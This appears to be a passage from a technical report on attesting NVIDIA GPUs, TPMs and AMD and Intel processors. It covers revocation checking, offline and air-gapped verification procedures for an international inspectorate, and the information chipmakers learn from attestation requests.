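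NVIDIA's list of claims is out of date. NVIDIA still lists the architecture check as passing for Ampere, an older generation, and Hopper, but the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample also pass it.

NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of the current SDK, written in C++, in January 2026. Version 1.2.0, released in March, is the latest in NVIDIA's archive of the SDK, although NVIDIA may have released another since. The C++ SDK replaces older Python packages, whose support ends on 15 September 2026 according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. Much of the published advice about the "local GPU verifier" concerns those older packages.

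### What customers can store

According to NVIDIA's *RIM Store*, the SDK can load RIMs from the local file system or from a remote service. The remote option uses NVIDIA's address unless the customer supplies another. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature on the file either way, so loading RIMs from a folder does not weaken the authenticity check.

A stored RIM also stays correct for as long as the GPU runs the driver or VBIOS version it describes. It can still become unusable if NVIDIA revokes the certificate that signed it or if that certificate expires. In Intel's sample, the VBIOS RIM's certificate expires on 17 October 2027 and the driver RIM's on 8 December 2027, so a customer with stored copies would then have to replace them or ignore the dates. NVIDIA gives little guidance on when to refresh stored copies. IETF noted in 2025 that the RIM Service sent no caching instructions with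 its files, and the person who filed the feature request found no recommended refresh interval.

Customers also have to make sure that their software uses the folder. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* for the SDK's Rust interface includes a complete example that opens a folder of RIMs and sets up an OCSP client, but never passes either of them to the object that performs the attestation. The example seems to use the SDK's default sources instead. A programmer who copied it could believe that the check used local files while the software fetched everything from NVIDIA. Customers can test for this by disconnecting the network and seeing whether the check still finds its RIMs.

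Revocation checking is less flexible because the client in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* takes a server address, and NVIDIA describes no way to load a CRL instead. NVIDIA does use CRLs elsewhere. IETF found addresses for both an OCSP server and a CRL in the certificate that signs reference values for the ConnectX-7, an NVIDIA network card. If GPU certificates came with CRLs that the SDK could read, a customer could download one file and check thousands of GPUs without querying an OCSP server about any of them.

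A customer who wants to work without NVIDIA's OCSP service therefore needs a server that returns stored OCSP answers. The SDK's default policy rejects stored answers. It requires a status of "good" and a nonce that matches the one the verifier just sent, and NVIDIA signed the stored answer before that nonce existed. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* lets customers turn off the nonce check for systems that rely on cached answers, and recommends that they then use an encrypted connection to the server as a partial defence against someone replaying an old answer.

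The encryption protects against an attacker on the network between the verifier and the cache, but not against the cache's operator, who can choose which stored answer to return. The dates on each answer limit how long the operator can reuse it, provided the verifier enforces them. In a sample from NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the answer was valid from 05:56 on 11 September 2024 to 05:56 the next day. If NVIDIA had revoked that certificate at 06:00 on the first day, a cache could have kept presenting it as good for almost 24 hours.

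An isolated site must therefore either obtain fresh OCSP responses every day or accept a weaker policy. In NVIDIA's reference designs, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* calls for a connection to NVIDIA's collateral service "or local cache" and includes a test that the system rejects expired collateral. Because the SDK accepts any OCSP server address, a customer could in principle build such a cache without Trust Outpost, if NVIDIA's licence allows it.

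NVIDIA also uses revocation to manage releases. It marks the certificates behind RIMs for early-access software as "on hold", a temporary form of revocation, and the SDK rejects them unless the customer allows it. A revocation check can therefore fail only because NVIDIA has not yet released a driver for general use, even though nothing is wrong with the key. A verifier that treats every failed check as evidence of tampering could wrongly accuse a data centre that was testing new software.

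### Is NRAS the "most secure" route?

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* says that attestation through NRAS offers the highest level of security and operational simplicity. The only reason the page gives is that NRAS uses NVIDIA's cloud services for a comprehensive check.

NVIDIA gives part of a better argument for the label in its introduction to the RIM Service, where it says that hosting the reference values outside the customer's infrastructure keeps them away from systems that an attacker may have compromised. The same reasoning applies to the comparison. An intruder who controls the customer's servers may be able to alter a verifier there, but cannot alter one at NVIDIA. For a company that trusts NVIDIA and worries about its own administrators or its cloud provider, NRAS is probably the safest of the three routes.

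For a verifier who distrusts NVIDIA, the ranking changes, because NVIDIA keeps all four of its roles under NRAS. NVIDIA could pass a GPU whose measurements don't match, or fail a compliant one. The relying party would have little chance of detecting this from the sample token, which gives the result of the comparison only as "success" and omits the measurements. NRAS runs in an attested enclave, which may stop the cloud company that hosts it from interfering. But to rule out interference by NVIDIA, an outsider would have to check the enclave's own attestation and examine the code it runs.

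The relying party can guard against false verdicts by collecting the same evidence and checking a sample of GPUs on its own computer. If NRAS gave a false verdict on one of them, the relying party could show anyone the token signed by NVIDIA, along with the report signed by the GPU and the RIMs signed by NVIDIA that contradict it. A customer of Intel's old service could not do this, because only Intel could read the signature in a quote.

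As with any local check, false keys and backdoored firmware would still pass. NVIDIA also signs each fresh OCSP answer for a particular request, so it could tell one verifier that a certificate is good and another that it is revoked, and neither would know unless they compared answers. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA does best to collect evidence with its own nonce, check it on its own computer against stored RIMs, and keep every file. If it uses cached OCSP answers, its revocation information will be less current.

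### Why the processor's maker is also involved

Intel states that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment (an area that protects code and data from the rest of the machine). The driver, the operating system and the customer's application run on the CPU. In confidential computing, they run inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the server's owner. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and then encrypt the data they send each other, so the owner cannot read it.

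Without a protected virtual machine, encryption on the GPU is not enough. The feature request, from a user whose set-up lacked one, describes how, when a company loads a secret AI model, the decryption key and the decrypted model sit briefly in the server's ordinary memory before reaching the GPU, where a privileged administrator can copy them. The GPU would still pass attestation, because nothing on it had changed.

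The GPU's report also doesn't measure the operating system or the application, so a dishonest operator could run a genuine GPU with approved firmware and leak data through an altered application. The processor's attestation covers the virtual machine and can reveal such a change if it includes suitable measurements. It can also show that a local verifier inside the virtual machine is the expected program, which gives an outsider more reason to trust that verifier's result.

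In combined attestation, the client collects evidence from both the processor and the GPU. With Intel's service, Trust Authority checks the quote from the virtual machine, sends the GPU evidence to NRAS, checks the certificate behind the token NRAS returns, and places that token inside its own. The relying party then receives both companies' results in one token. The relying party can also do both checks itself, using Intel's eight files for the processor and NVIDIA's certificates, RIMs and OCSP responses for the GPU.

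A confidential workload therefore depends on both NVIDIA and the maker of the server's processor. Either company can make a sound machine fail verification by revoking a certificate or changing its reference values. A leaked key at either company can also undermine the result. An attacker with a key like the one used in the TEE.fail attack, but for confidential virtual machines, could present an unprotected server as a protected one and read the customer's data, while the genuine GPU inside it passed every check. The processor usually comes from Intel or AMD, which are American companies like NVIDIA, so the second vendor does not reassure a verifier worried about pressure from the US government.

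An inspectorate that only wants to know whether a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware depends less on the CPU. The GPU signs its own report, which the host's software can withhold but cannot forge. If the inspectorate also wants to know what the GPU is being used for, it needs evidence about the software on the CPU, and so must also rely on the CPU's vendor. Even the narrower check may require a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines, because NVIDIA supports attestation for confidential computing only inside such a machine, on two versions of Ubuntu. A data centre without such CPUs would have to upgrade before inspectors could use this procedure.

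## How do TPM and AMD certificates work without a vendor verdict?

Checking a TPM or an AMD server processor requires far less from its maker than checking an NVIDIA GPU does. The maker certifies keys, and the verifier does the remaining checks without asking the maker for a result.

A TPM is a small security processor, either a separate chip on the motherboard or part of the main processor. During measured boot, each program sends the TPM a hash of the next one. The TPM hashes this together with the value already in one of its registers and stores the result there, so later software can add to the record but cannot erase it. On request, the TPM signs the registers along with a nonce. The signed values describe the host computer's start-up software but reveal little about the firmware of a GPU in the same machine.

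### The endorsement key

Every TPM has its own endorsement key (EK), a key pair whose private half stays inside the TPM. The TPM's manufacturer usually signs a certificate for the public half and stores it in the TPM's permanent memory. A verifier can read the certificate from the TPM and check it against the manufacturer's root certificate without contacting anyone. wolfSSL's *Verifying TPM Endorsement Certificates with wolfTPM* presents a small program that does this for TPMs from Infineon and STMicroelectronics.

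The EK normally only decrypts. Linderud (2026), in *ACME device attestation, smallstep and pkcs11*, explains that this protects privacy, because no service can demand a signature from a key that uniquely identifies the machine. The TPM creates separate attestation keys (AKs) for signing, as many as the owner wants. But the manufacturer's certificate covers only the EK, so the verifier needs some other way to tell that an AK belongs to a genuine TPM.

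### Credential activation

A procedure called credential activation links the two keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), from the industry body that writes the TPM standard, outlines the usual exchange:

1. The host asks for a credential for its AK. It sends the AK's public half and the EK certificate.
2. The verifier checks the EK certificate, chooses a random secret and encrypts it to the EK. It also ties the encrypted secret to the AK's name, which is a hash of the AK's public key and properties.
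3. The host passes the encrypted secret to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it and releases it only if the TPM holds the AK with that name. The host returns the secret.
4. The verifier confirms that the secret is correct and accepts the AK, typically by issuing a certificate for it.

A host without the right TPM cannot decrypt the secret. A host that submits a key made in ordinary software also fails, provided the verifier requires properties that only a non-exportable key created inside a TPM can have. The exchange involves only the verifier and the host. The attestation key (AK) can then sign any number of reports, and anyone who accepts its certificate can check them offline.

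Activation does not reveal which firmware the TPM runs. The Trusted Computing Group describes an exchange that also reports the firmware version, using the same number of messages. The verifier encrypts a temporary secret key to the EK, and the TPM uses that key to authenticate a statement containing the AK's name and the TPM's firmware version. The firmware reports its own version, so malicious firmware could presumably give a false one. Some newer TPMs have a firmware-limited EK, which changes whenever the firmware does. The TPM's start-up code certifies the new EK, so altered firmware cannot keep using the old one.

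### Who could run a privacy CA?

If every relying party performed credential activation itself, each would see the EK, so using separate AKs would not hide the TPM's identity. Instead, an intermediary called a privacy CA, or attestation CA, can perform the activation once and issue a certificate for the AK. Relying parties then see only that certificate.

In a paper for ETISS's *Research Workshop on Challenges for Trusted Computing* (2008), Balfe, Gallery and colleagues objected that a privacy CA can use a machine's EK to link all of its AKs, so a dishonest CA would defeat the purpose. They also saw no clear business model for a commercial privacy CA. Cryptographers designed direct anonymous attestation, an optional TPM feature, to prevent the CA from linking keys.

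Device owners can run their own privacy CA. Linderud wrote one for a home network with two or three devices. The owner enrols a hash of each machine's EK, and the CA certifies AKs only for enrolled machines. Large organisations can use ready-made software. *TCG Announces Two New Open Source Credentialing Tools for Trusted Supply Chain* describes an open-source attestation CA that tests whether the claimed manufacturer made a device and whether it contains the agreed components.

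An inspectorate could also run one. Inspectors could record the EKs of the declared servers during a visit and afterwards accept AKs only from those servers. They would have to refuse the privacy-preserving mode that the TPM protocols allow, because a host could use it to make one server answer in place of several. In this mode, the host sends other machines' EK certificates along with its own, and the verifier encrypts the same secret to all of them, so the verifier learns only that one of those TPMs holds the AK.

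### Collecting and vetting the roots

A verifier needs one root certificate to check Intel quotes, but to check TPMs it needs at least one for each manufacturer, plus intermediate certificates, and this set of certificates changes over time. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM & OPTIGA™ Trust certificates* lists separate intermediate authorities for different products and firmware versions. According to *Nuvoton Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Endorsement Key (EK) Certificate Chain* (Cohen, 2020), Nuvoton issued its first list in June 2020 and had revised it eight times by May 2023, either to add certificates or to correct errors.

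Several organisations collect these certificates, but no list is clearly complete:

- Microsoft's *Install trusted TPM root certificates* offers a signed package for Windows servers that check other machines' TPMs. Administrators whose TPMs are not in it have to ask the TPM vendor or server manufacturer.
- Debian, a Linux distribution, includes certificates from Infineon, Intel, NationZ, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics in its tss2 package, but apparently none from AMD.
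- A community project, tpm-ca-certificates, combines manufacturers' roots in one file. The developer loicsikidi, in *tpm-trust*, offers a checking tool that relies on this file and warns that it covers a limited set of manufacturers. The tool's list of successfully tested hardware has one entry, a Nuvoton TPM.

In *Tinkering with TPM2 device attestation*, the owner of a laptop with an AMD processor reported that they couldn't find the next intermediate certificate, even in Microsoft's package. The TPM had Microsoft's manufacturer code. The certificates for some of AMD's built-in TPMs descend from a Microsoft root, so a verifier can't always identify the root it needs from the processor's brand.

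The verifier must also decide which manufacturers to trust. Microsoft's installation script accepts every vendor in the package unless the administrator deletes some of the folders first. STMicroelectronics' *ST trusted platform module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* presents its certificates as independently endorsed, because the certificate company GlobalSign signs the roots for most of its products. GlobalSign's signature helps confirm that a root belongs to STMicroelectronics, but it does not show that each EK certified below that root belongs to a real TPM.

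The variety of manufacturers also helps a verifier who distrusts one of them. Infineon is German, Nuvoton Taiwanese and NationZ Chinese, so two states could agree to use separate TPM chips from a company based in neither. They have much less choice of accelerators and server processors.

### Missing certificates and failed revocation checks

Balfe and colleagues found in 2008 that only Infineon's TPMs came with EK certificates. STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton now install them at manufacture, but Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* still warns that not every TPM has one. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that manufacturers update their procurement policies to require TPMs with EK certificates.

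Sometimes the certificate exists but is not in the TPM. A common command-line tool, documented in Arch Linux's *tpm2_getekcertificate(1)* manual, first looks in the TPM's own memory. If it finds nothing and Intel made the TPM, it contacts Intel's certificate server. For other makes, the user can supply a server's address. In the tool's offline mode, one connected computer uses the public halves of other machines' EKs to fetch their certificates, so a factory or an isolated site can collect certificates without connecting each machine to the internet.

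If no certificate exists, an organisation can still enrol the EK itself, as Linderud does, but it needs its own reason to believe the TPM is genuine. Owners can also put their own certificates on their machines. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* contrasts this with relying on the manufacturer's key.

Revocation is less consistent than in Intel's system. Microsoft's *Processing Rules for Key Attestation Based on Certificates* requires a Windows certificate authority to check for revocation only if the EK certificate contains revocation information. loicsikidi's tool checks by default but has an option to skip the check when the servers that publish revocation lists are unavailable. Skipping it keeps genuine machines working but could let a TPM with a revoked key pass. A verifier that had already collected the lists from every manufacturer could still check during some outages.

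Balfe and colleagues point out that when an EK is revoked, the AK certificates based on it should be revoked too, and that several privacy CAs may have issued them. Each CA therefore has to learn about the revocation and act on it.

### AMD's certificate for each chip and firmware version

SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. The processor's firmware signs an attestation report, usually with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Unlike a TPM's EK, the VCEK signs evidence directly, so it doesn't need credential activation or a privacy CA. A verifier that checks a VCEK signature also learns which chip signed.

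Each VCEK belongs to one chip running one set of firmware versions. According to *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the confidential-computing company enclaive, the chip derives this key from a secret unique to it. An updated chip can still derive the keys for its older versions but not for versions newer than its own, so its keys cannot make outdated firmware appear up to date.

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the certificate and the Key Distribution System (KDS), the server that supplies it. An operator or verifier requests the certificate from a web address that contains the processor's product name, the chip's identifier, and the version numbers of firmware components such as the bootloader and microcode. The KDS returns a certificate containing the chip's public key, its identifier, and those version numbers. AMD's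 intermediate key for that product signs the VCEK certificate, and its root key for the product signs the intermediate certificate. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years, and the VCEK certificate is valid for seven.

AMD generates the certificate when the request arrives and does not store it. The request does not include the chip's public key, so AMD must be able to compute it. This strongly suggests that AMD keeps the secrets from which chips derive their VCEKs. If so, someone with access to those secrets could sign false reports that appear to come from any chip.

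An operator needs to fetch a certificate only once for each chip and set of firmware versions. The KDS may reject identical requests made within 10 seconds of each other, which is another reason to store the certificate. The verifier can take the stored certificate from the operator because AMD's signature makes it hard to forge.

AMD says in its specification that customers can also fetch certificates for versions newer than the released firmware, so that an update doesn't have to wait for them. But the specification also lists an error for any version number above the latest one. Both can be true if AMD raises the "latest" number when it announces an update, before releasing the firmware. In that case, an isolated site could get certificates for the next update in advance, but could not collect all of a processor's future certificates on the day of purchase.

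AMD publishes a revocation list for each product, which verifiers can download and store. AMD apparently can't use the list to revoke one chip's certificate, because revocation lists identify certificates by serial number and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. AMD could revoke a product's intermediate certificate, but every chip that depended on it would then fail verification. A verifier that learned of one leaked VCEK would probably have to keep its own list of rejected chip identifiers.

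### The cloud provider's key

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key that cloud providers can use instead. Each VLEK belongs to one provider and one set of firmware versions. AMD keeps a secret seed for each combination of provider and processor product, and the provider requests key material derived from that seed, along with the certificates. The certificate names the provider and contains no chip identifier.

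A VLEK certificate shows a customer that the report came from a processor that the named provider had set up, but not which one. This is enough for most people who rent a virtual machine, and it keeps them from tracking the provider's hardware. The certificate would not help an inspectorate count processors, because many chips can sign with the same key. A leaked VLEK is also more damaging than a leaked VCEK, since an attacker could use it to imitate any of the provider's processors running the firmware versions tied to that key.

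### Do AMD's accelerators offer the same?

AMD advertises attestation for its recent Instinct accelerators, but its published procedure for checking certificates covers only its CPUs. In a brochure, AMD claims "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" verifies the authenticity of GPUs in the MI350 series. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a Trusted Computing Group standard in which a chip derives its identity from a built-in secret and a measurement of its firmware. AMD makes the same claim for the MI350P and suggests pairing it with EPYC CPUs to run confidential AI workloads.

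If AMD follows the standard, the accelerators probably have the basic components for attestation. But an outside verifier also needs AMD's root certificate for the accelerators, reference values for their firmware, revocation data and a way to request evidence with its own nonce. The KDS specification lists only processor families (Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin), and a VCEK from a server's processor does not show that an Instinct accelerator in the same server is genuine. On this basis, AMD's accelerators are not yet a documented alternative to NVIDIA's for an inspectorate that wants to check evidence itself.

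### How often each chip needs its vendor

The designs differ widely in how often someone has to ask the vendor about a particular chip. The table assumes that a chip stays in service for five years, a verifier checks it once a day, and two security updates a year change its version numbers. It counts only requests about that chip's own certificates, not downloads such as revocation lists, which can serve thousands of chips.

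| Design | Requests about one chip in five years | Reason for the requests | Data that many chips share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel DCAP | Up to 11 | A certificate at registration and another after each update | Revocation lists, TCB Info and QE Identity |
| NVIDIA, default local check | About 3,650 | Two OCSP queries a day, for the attestation key and the identity key | RIMs and OCSP answers for shared certificates |
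| TPM | 0, or 1 if the certificate is not in the TPM | Fetching the missing certificate | Manufacturers' certificates and revocation lists |
| AMD SEV-SNP with VCEK | Up to 11 | A certificate at first use and another after each update | Product certificates and revocation lists |

With VLEK, a cloud provider can use one certificate for all its processors of the same product and firmware version, though it also has to get the key material from AMD.

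Checking more often would not change the figures for Intel, AMD or TPMs. For NVIDIA, monthly checks would cut the number to about 120. If OCSP responses expire after 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's sample, a cache would not reduce the figure for daily checks, but it would keep the figure from rising if the verifier checked every hour.

Checking 10,000 chips daily for five years would take at most 110,000 requests to Intel or AMD, at most 10,000 to TPM manufacturers, and about 36.5 million to NVIDIA. Intel and AMD customers can also batch their requests when they install servers or prepare updates, whereas NVIDIA's default queries happen during each check. All of the requests to NVIDIA are for revocation checking, so their number could fall to zero if customers could download a revocation list instead.

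## How can chips be attested in an air-gapped or classified facility?

A site with no outside connection can still attest its chips if people carry in the files that a verifier would otherwise download. Checking a signature needs no network, and the nonce and the evidence can stay inside the building. However, revocation data gets older while it is being carried in, and some chipmakers require information about the site's chips before they will issue certificates for them.

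### A procedure for an inspectorate and a suspicious host

Suppose again that one state's inspectorate is checking 10,000 accelerators in another state, but the data centre is now air-gapped. The inspectorate fears that the host will give the verifier old data. The host fears that the inspectors' equipment will bring in malicious software or take out secrets. Control could be divided like this:

| Step | Who controls the medium or machine | How the inspectorate checks | How the host checks |
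|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect certificates, reference values and revocation data outside | Each side, on its own computer | Verifies the chipmaker's signatures and compares file hashes with the host's | Does the same |
| 2. Carry the files in | The host supplies write-once discs and keeps them afterwards | Recomputes the hashes inside | Scans the discs on a separate computer first |
| 3. Install the root certificates, once | Both sides together | Compares each root's hash with a copy obtained at home | Does the same with its own copy |
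| 4. Issue a nonce | Each side, with its own random number generator | Its own number makes the nonce fresh | Its own number stops the inspectors from choosing the nonce |
| 5. Verify the evidence | Both sides lock and seal the verifier | Inspects the seals and the hash of the software | Does the same, and looks for hidden transmitters |
| 6. Release the result | The host controls what leaves | Reads the result on the verifier's own display | Confirms that nothing else leaves |

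The discs don't need to be kept secret, and a courier cannot forge a file that the chipmaker signed. A courier could still swap in an older signed file, so both sides compare hashes. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists corrupted RIMs and expired certificates among the causes of failed checks. An administrator can save trips by checking for both outside the facility before writing the disc.

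If the host's chips had a backdoor that responded to particular numbers, an inspector who chose the nonce could trigger it. To prevent this, the host and the inspector each pick a random number and exchange hashes of them. Both then reveal their numbers, and the verifier hashes the two together to make the nonce. Neither side can control the nonce, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

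### How stale the revocation data can get

Let T be the interval between downloads, and D the delay between downloading the files and installing them inside the site. In the worst case, the chipmaker revokes a key just after a download. The next download comes T days later and takes another D days to arrive, so:

exposure window = T + D

If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average is T/2 + D. Both figures are measured from the revocation, not from the theft of the key, which the chipmaker may not notice for months.

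With a download every 30 days and a five-day transfer, the window is 35 days and the average is 20 days. A faster courier that took one day would only cut the window to 31 days, while weekly downloads with the same five-day transfer would cut it to 12.

With monthly downloads, verification files can expire before their replacements arrive. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the data for verifying quotes currently expires 30 days after download. If the transfer takes five days, files downloaded on day 0 would arrive on day 5 and expire on day 30, but their replacements would not arrive until day 35. A strict verifier would reject every Intel processor on the site for those five days of each cycle. To avoid the gap, the time between downloads plus the transfer time must not exceed the files' lifetime, so a site with a five-day transfer has to download at least every 25 days.

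For example, a site that downloaded its revocation list on 8 November 2025, just before Intel updated it, would have accepted the forged TEE.fail quotes until 8 December if it enforced the list's expiry date. If it ignored that date, it would have accepted them until the next delivery on 13 December.

Expiry dates can allow a site to use old files for too long. Intel's guide includes a sample of the root revocation list that was valid from 3 April 2023 to 2 April 2024, so a site that relied on the date alone could have used it for a year. The two sides should agree on their own maximum age for each file.

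NVIDIA's data can expire before it reaches the site. An OCSP response that lasts 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's sample, would have expired four days before it arrived. The site would have to ignore the response's own dates and apply an agreed limit, such as 35 days. The SDK's built-in cache doesn't allow this because it won't keep a response past its next-update time, even if the customer sets a longer storage time, so someone would have to write a different cache and adjust the verifier. The site would also need new responses each month for two certificates per chip, or 20,000 responses for 10,000 accelerators.

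The verifier can partly make up for outdated revocation data by keeping all the evidence under seal and checking it again when newer data arrives. This would show which earlier passes depended on a key that the chipmaker had already revoked. Rechecking doesn't help a customer who has already sent secret data to a fake machine. An inspectorate doesn't send secrets to the chips it checks, so finding the problem a month late may be acceptable.

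### A clock both sides trust

A verifier needs the current date to enforce expiry dates, but an isolated machine cannot get it from the internet. Whoever sets the clock can therefore affect the result. A host could make an old revocation list look current by turning the clock back, and inspectors could make compliant chips fail by turning it forward.

The files remain valid for days or weeks, so a clock error of an hour hardly matters, and an inspector can check the clock against a wristwatch at each delivery. Between deliveries, the verifier could read two clocks, one from each side, and stop if they differ by more than an hour. A satellite receiver is less suitable because a classified site may forbid it and the host could feed it a false signal.

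The verifier can also use the signed files to check the clock. If a revocation list was issued on 1 June, the current date cannot be earlier than 1 June. A verifier that stores the latest issue date it has seen can refuse to start when the clock shows an earlier date. This catches a clock that someone has turned back to before the latest issue date, but not one that stopped after it.

### Stale-cache attacks

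Someone who controls the stored files can attack the check without forging anything, by withholding newer ones. The RFC Editor's specification of the OCSP nonce offers two remedies for old OCSP responses: a nonce in each query and a short validity period. Neither works across an air gap, where every response is days old when it arrives. An inspectorate should therefore expect the OCSP nonce check in NVIDIA's results to fail at an isolated site, and check the response's date instead.

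The host should not hold the revocation data alone, because it benefits from an outdated list. Inspectors who held all the stored files could make compliant chips fail by leaving out the reference values for a new driver. It is better for each side to load its own copy and for the verifier to use whichever validly signed file is newer. Neither side can forge a newer file, so the data stays current if at least one side is honest.

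A host that fears politically motivated revocations may object to this rule, because a new revocation list takes effect as soon as the inspectors deliver it. The agreement could treat a newly revoked certificate as a reason for the host and inspectors to examine the chip together, not as proof of a violation.

The host can safely supply its own certificates but not the revocation list. An outdated or wrong certificate makes a chip fail attestation, whereas an outdated revocation list can let a chip pass when it should fail. In *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, the machine under test sends its AMD certificates with its report, while the verifier holds the revocation list.

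### What vendors support and what goes wrong

Intel has the most detailed offline procedure of the three chipmakers. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes how a tool on each server collects the data that identifies the platform, and an administrator exports this data from the site's caching server to a file. A connected computer elsewhere uses the file to fetch certificates and verification data from Intel, and the administrator imports the results. A site without a caching server can use Intel's *PCS Client Tool* to save the data as cache files. For the monthly refresh, the administrator gives the connected computer a platform list containing only empty brackets. The computer then fetches the revocation lists, TCB Info and enclave identities without sending Intel anything about the site's servers.

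Security updates are harder, because affected servers need new certificates. Intel tells offline operators to register every platform again and carry the new data out. If a server with several processors hasn't received a microcode patch it needs, Intel may be unable to issue some of the certificates, and the administrator has to patch the server and make a second round trip.

The registration data is also easy to lose. On servers with Xeon Scalable processors, it includes a platform manifest, a file that describes all the server's processors and contains their shared keys, encrypted so that only Intel can read them. Once Intel's tool has collected the manifest, the server will not produce it again. An operator who loses the file has to factory-reset SGX, which creates new keys and requires a new registration.

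In the Intel forum thread *Pccs use offline mode , Failed to get PCK certs*, the user yeqichao described an offline set-up that failed because the collected file contained no manifest. An Intel moderator suggested a factory reset and warned that it would make any data sealed under the old keys unrecoverable. The user found a less drastic fix, which was to set the server to boot in UEFI mode, the modern start-up method that the tool relies on.

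For AMD processors, Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* tells operators to install certificates again after every firmware update. For offline use, Fortanix, which makes key-management software, has operators copy an identity file from each server to a connected computer, much as Intel does. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* covers a verifier that customers run themselves at disconnected sites with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP machines.

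In one air-gapped system with an H200, even NVIDIA's local verifier failed because its request to the OCSP server timed out. An air-gapped site needs stored RIMs and an OCSP cache such as Trust Outpost.

### A vendor's appliance or the inspectorate's own verifier

An appliance from the chipmaker is easier to install and keep up to date, because the chipmaker already knows the file formats, including those for upcoming products. But NVIDIA supplies Trust Outpost only under an agreement, so it could refuse to supply an inspectorate or withdraw support later. An appliance running the chipmaker's closed software is also a poor choice if either side distrusts the chipmaker. The host would have to let it into a classified site, and the inspectorate would have to trust its results.

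If the inspectorate writes its own verifier, both sides can read the code. Intel publishes its caching server as open-source software, along with a design guide for people who want to write their own. The inspectorate would have to keep up with format changes, and a mistake in its code could let a false report pass. It can reduce this risk by testing the verifier with bad inputs. NVIDIA's template for validating systems lists useful test cases, such as an altered software image and a GPU with confidential computing switched off, and requires that access be blocked in each case.

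The inspectorate's own verifier is probably the better choice, with the chipmaker's software as a comparison. Each side could compile the published code separately and check that the hashes match. Running the chipmaker's verifier on the same evidence would then expose errors in either verifier, and neither side would have to accept the chipmaker's result as final.

### Secrets in the requests and in the result

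The number of chips at a site and their serial numbers can be secret. Chip counts indicate how much computing power a military or intelligence agency has, and serial numbers could link the chips to a supplier or a particular shipment. Both can leak before attestation, because each certificate request to Intel or AMD and each revocation query to NVIDIA concerns a particular server or chip.

The host can hide much of this. It can obtain the processor certificates before the servers enter the site, in a batch with certificates for machines going elsewhere. For Intel servers, it can choose indirect registration, in which Intel says it does not store the manifest, although the host cannot confirm that. To avoid revealing which drivers the site uses, the host can download all the reference values from NVIDIA's RIM Service, which IETF found publishes a list of all its file identifiers. The OCSP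 queries are the hardest to hide because they recur and concern individual chips, but the host could mix in queries about GPUs elsewhere.

The attestation result can also reveal how many chips a site has. A report that 9,998 of 10,000 chips passed discloses the count, and so can a series of yes-or-no answers. If inspectors could repeatedly ask whether the site has more than a chosen number of chips, 14 answers would be enough to find the exact number among 16,384 possibilities. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them. The verifier also has to recognise declared chips without disclosing their identities, which can be done cryptographically.

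### The information barrier in warhead verification

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Radiation measurements can help confirm that a container holds a warhead or plutonium from one, but they can also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The proposed solution was an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002, and the United Kingdom and Norway later jointly developed a prototype.

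The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that its light is accurate. If the host keeps the box to protect its secrets, the inspectors may suspect tampering. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. With ten boxes, one used and one dismantled, the host's best chance of cheating undetected would be 28% (5/10 × 5/9), if it tampered with five. This assumes the inspectors recognise a tampered box when they open it. If they dismantled five boxes, the host's best chance would fall to 10%, if it tampered with only one.

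For chips, the box would be the sealed verifier, which would keep the evidence, chip identities and logs inside. It would be simpler than the nuclear warhead version because it needs only a computer that checks signatures and compares hashes, not a radiation detector. But a warhead measurement examines the object itself, whereas a green light from the chip verifier would mean only that the evidence matched what the chipmaker had signed.

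Using only a green and a red light would cause disputes, since a chip can fail attestation because collateral arrived late or because NVIDIA put a test driver's certificate on hold. A third light for missing or outdated collateral would separate most of these cases from suspicious ones while disclosing very little. The two sides could then wait for the next disc of collateral before accusing anyone.

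## What does a chipmaker learn from running attestation services?

A chipmaker that runs attestation services can learn which of its chips are in use, which firmware they run and roughly where they are. An air-gapped site can keep most of this private, but a connected site that follows NVIDIA's default procedure discloses some of it at every check. NVIDIA also offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which collects far more. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence.

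### What each request discloses

Some disclosure is unavoidable, because a request has to identify what the customer is asking about. The vendor can infer more from the time, origin and number of requests.

| Contact with the vendor | What the request has to contain | What the vendor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Full attestation request to NRAS | The GPU's certificates and its signed report, with firmware versions and settings | Requester's network address, time, GPUs per server, restarts, and the customer if it uses an API key |
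| OCSP query | The serial number of one certificate, which can identify one GPU | Address, time, fleet size, and how often someone checks each GPU |
| Reference-value download | The driver or VBIOS version, and so the GPU model | Address, and when a site changes its software |
| Certificate fetch from Intel or AMD | The processor's identifier and firmware versions | Address, number of servers, dates of updates, and the account holder at Intel |
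| Platform registration with Intel | A description of all the processors in one server | When the server entered service or had a factory reset |

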